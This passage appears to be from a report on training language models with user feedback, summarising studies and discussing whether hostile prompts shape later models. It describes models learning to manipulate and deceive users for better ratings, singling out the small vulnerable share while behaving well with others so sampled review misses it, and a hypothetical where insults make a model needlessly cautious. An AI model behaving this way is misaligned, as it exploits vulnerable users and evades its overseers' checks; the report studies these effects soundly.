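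### Models that single out the users they can influence

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like chats and booking a trip (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models went further than flattery and reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users when this brought better ratings.

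More worryingly, even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating everyone else properly. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers anyone else's from 0.7 to 0.2. Manipulating everybody would cut the average rating by 0.48, but manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.008, so training favours targeting them. A company that reads a random sample of conversations would mostly see good behaviour.

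Williams, Carroll and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training and having another model filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The users were simulated, so the study can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour, though the later GPT-4o episode suggests that some do reward flattery.

### Has anyone tested hostile or adapted prompts directly?

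No published experiment appears to test directly whether hostile or adapted prompts in training data change a later model. A direct test would have to train one model on such prompts and another on calm or plain versions of the same requests, which none of the studies above does. Some of these studies also remove part of the relevant material. *WildFeedback*, for example, filtered out some conversations with an automatic moderation tool and instructed the models that wrote its preferred answers to keep those answers safe.

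None of these projects controls for how users adapt to a model. Most of the prompts came from WildChat, whose users were writing for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the Llama, Qwen and Phi models learned from people who had adapted to another company's models. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI ran A/B tests, but the users in those tests had habits from earlier versions. At Cursor, a version may last only five hours, so users have little time to adapt to it before their feedback is used to train the next one.

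Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the prompts themselves. In two of their versions, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers from the prompt alone, and the only difference was whether the prompts were random or had drawn complaints. Across two models and two logs, the prompts that had drawn complaints gave better results on MT-Bench than random prompts did in two of four cases. (The paper reports three, but its scores show two.) On WildBench they gave worse results in all four, by less than a point in three cases and by 4.5 points in the other. So the choice of prompts can affect a model even when the same model writes all the answers. But prompts that draw complaints also differ from random ones in topic and difficulty, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of tone.

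Hostility could have a more direct effect in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which they say can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. The model would learn from both the reminder and the insult in the tenant's outburst. The reminder should teach it to stop at 80 words. If the insult would also have made the model write more cautiously, training would make it slightly more cautious with the next person who asks for an 80-word email, even if they ask politely.
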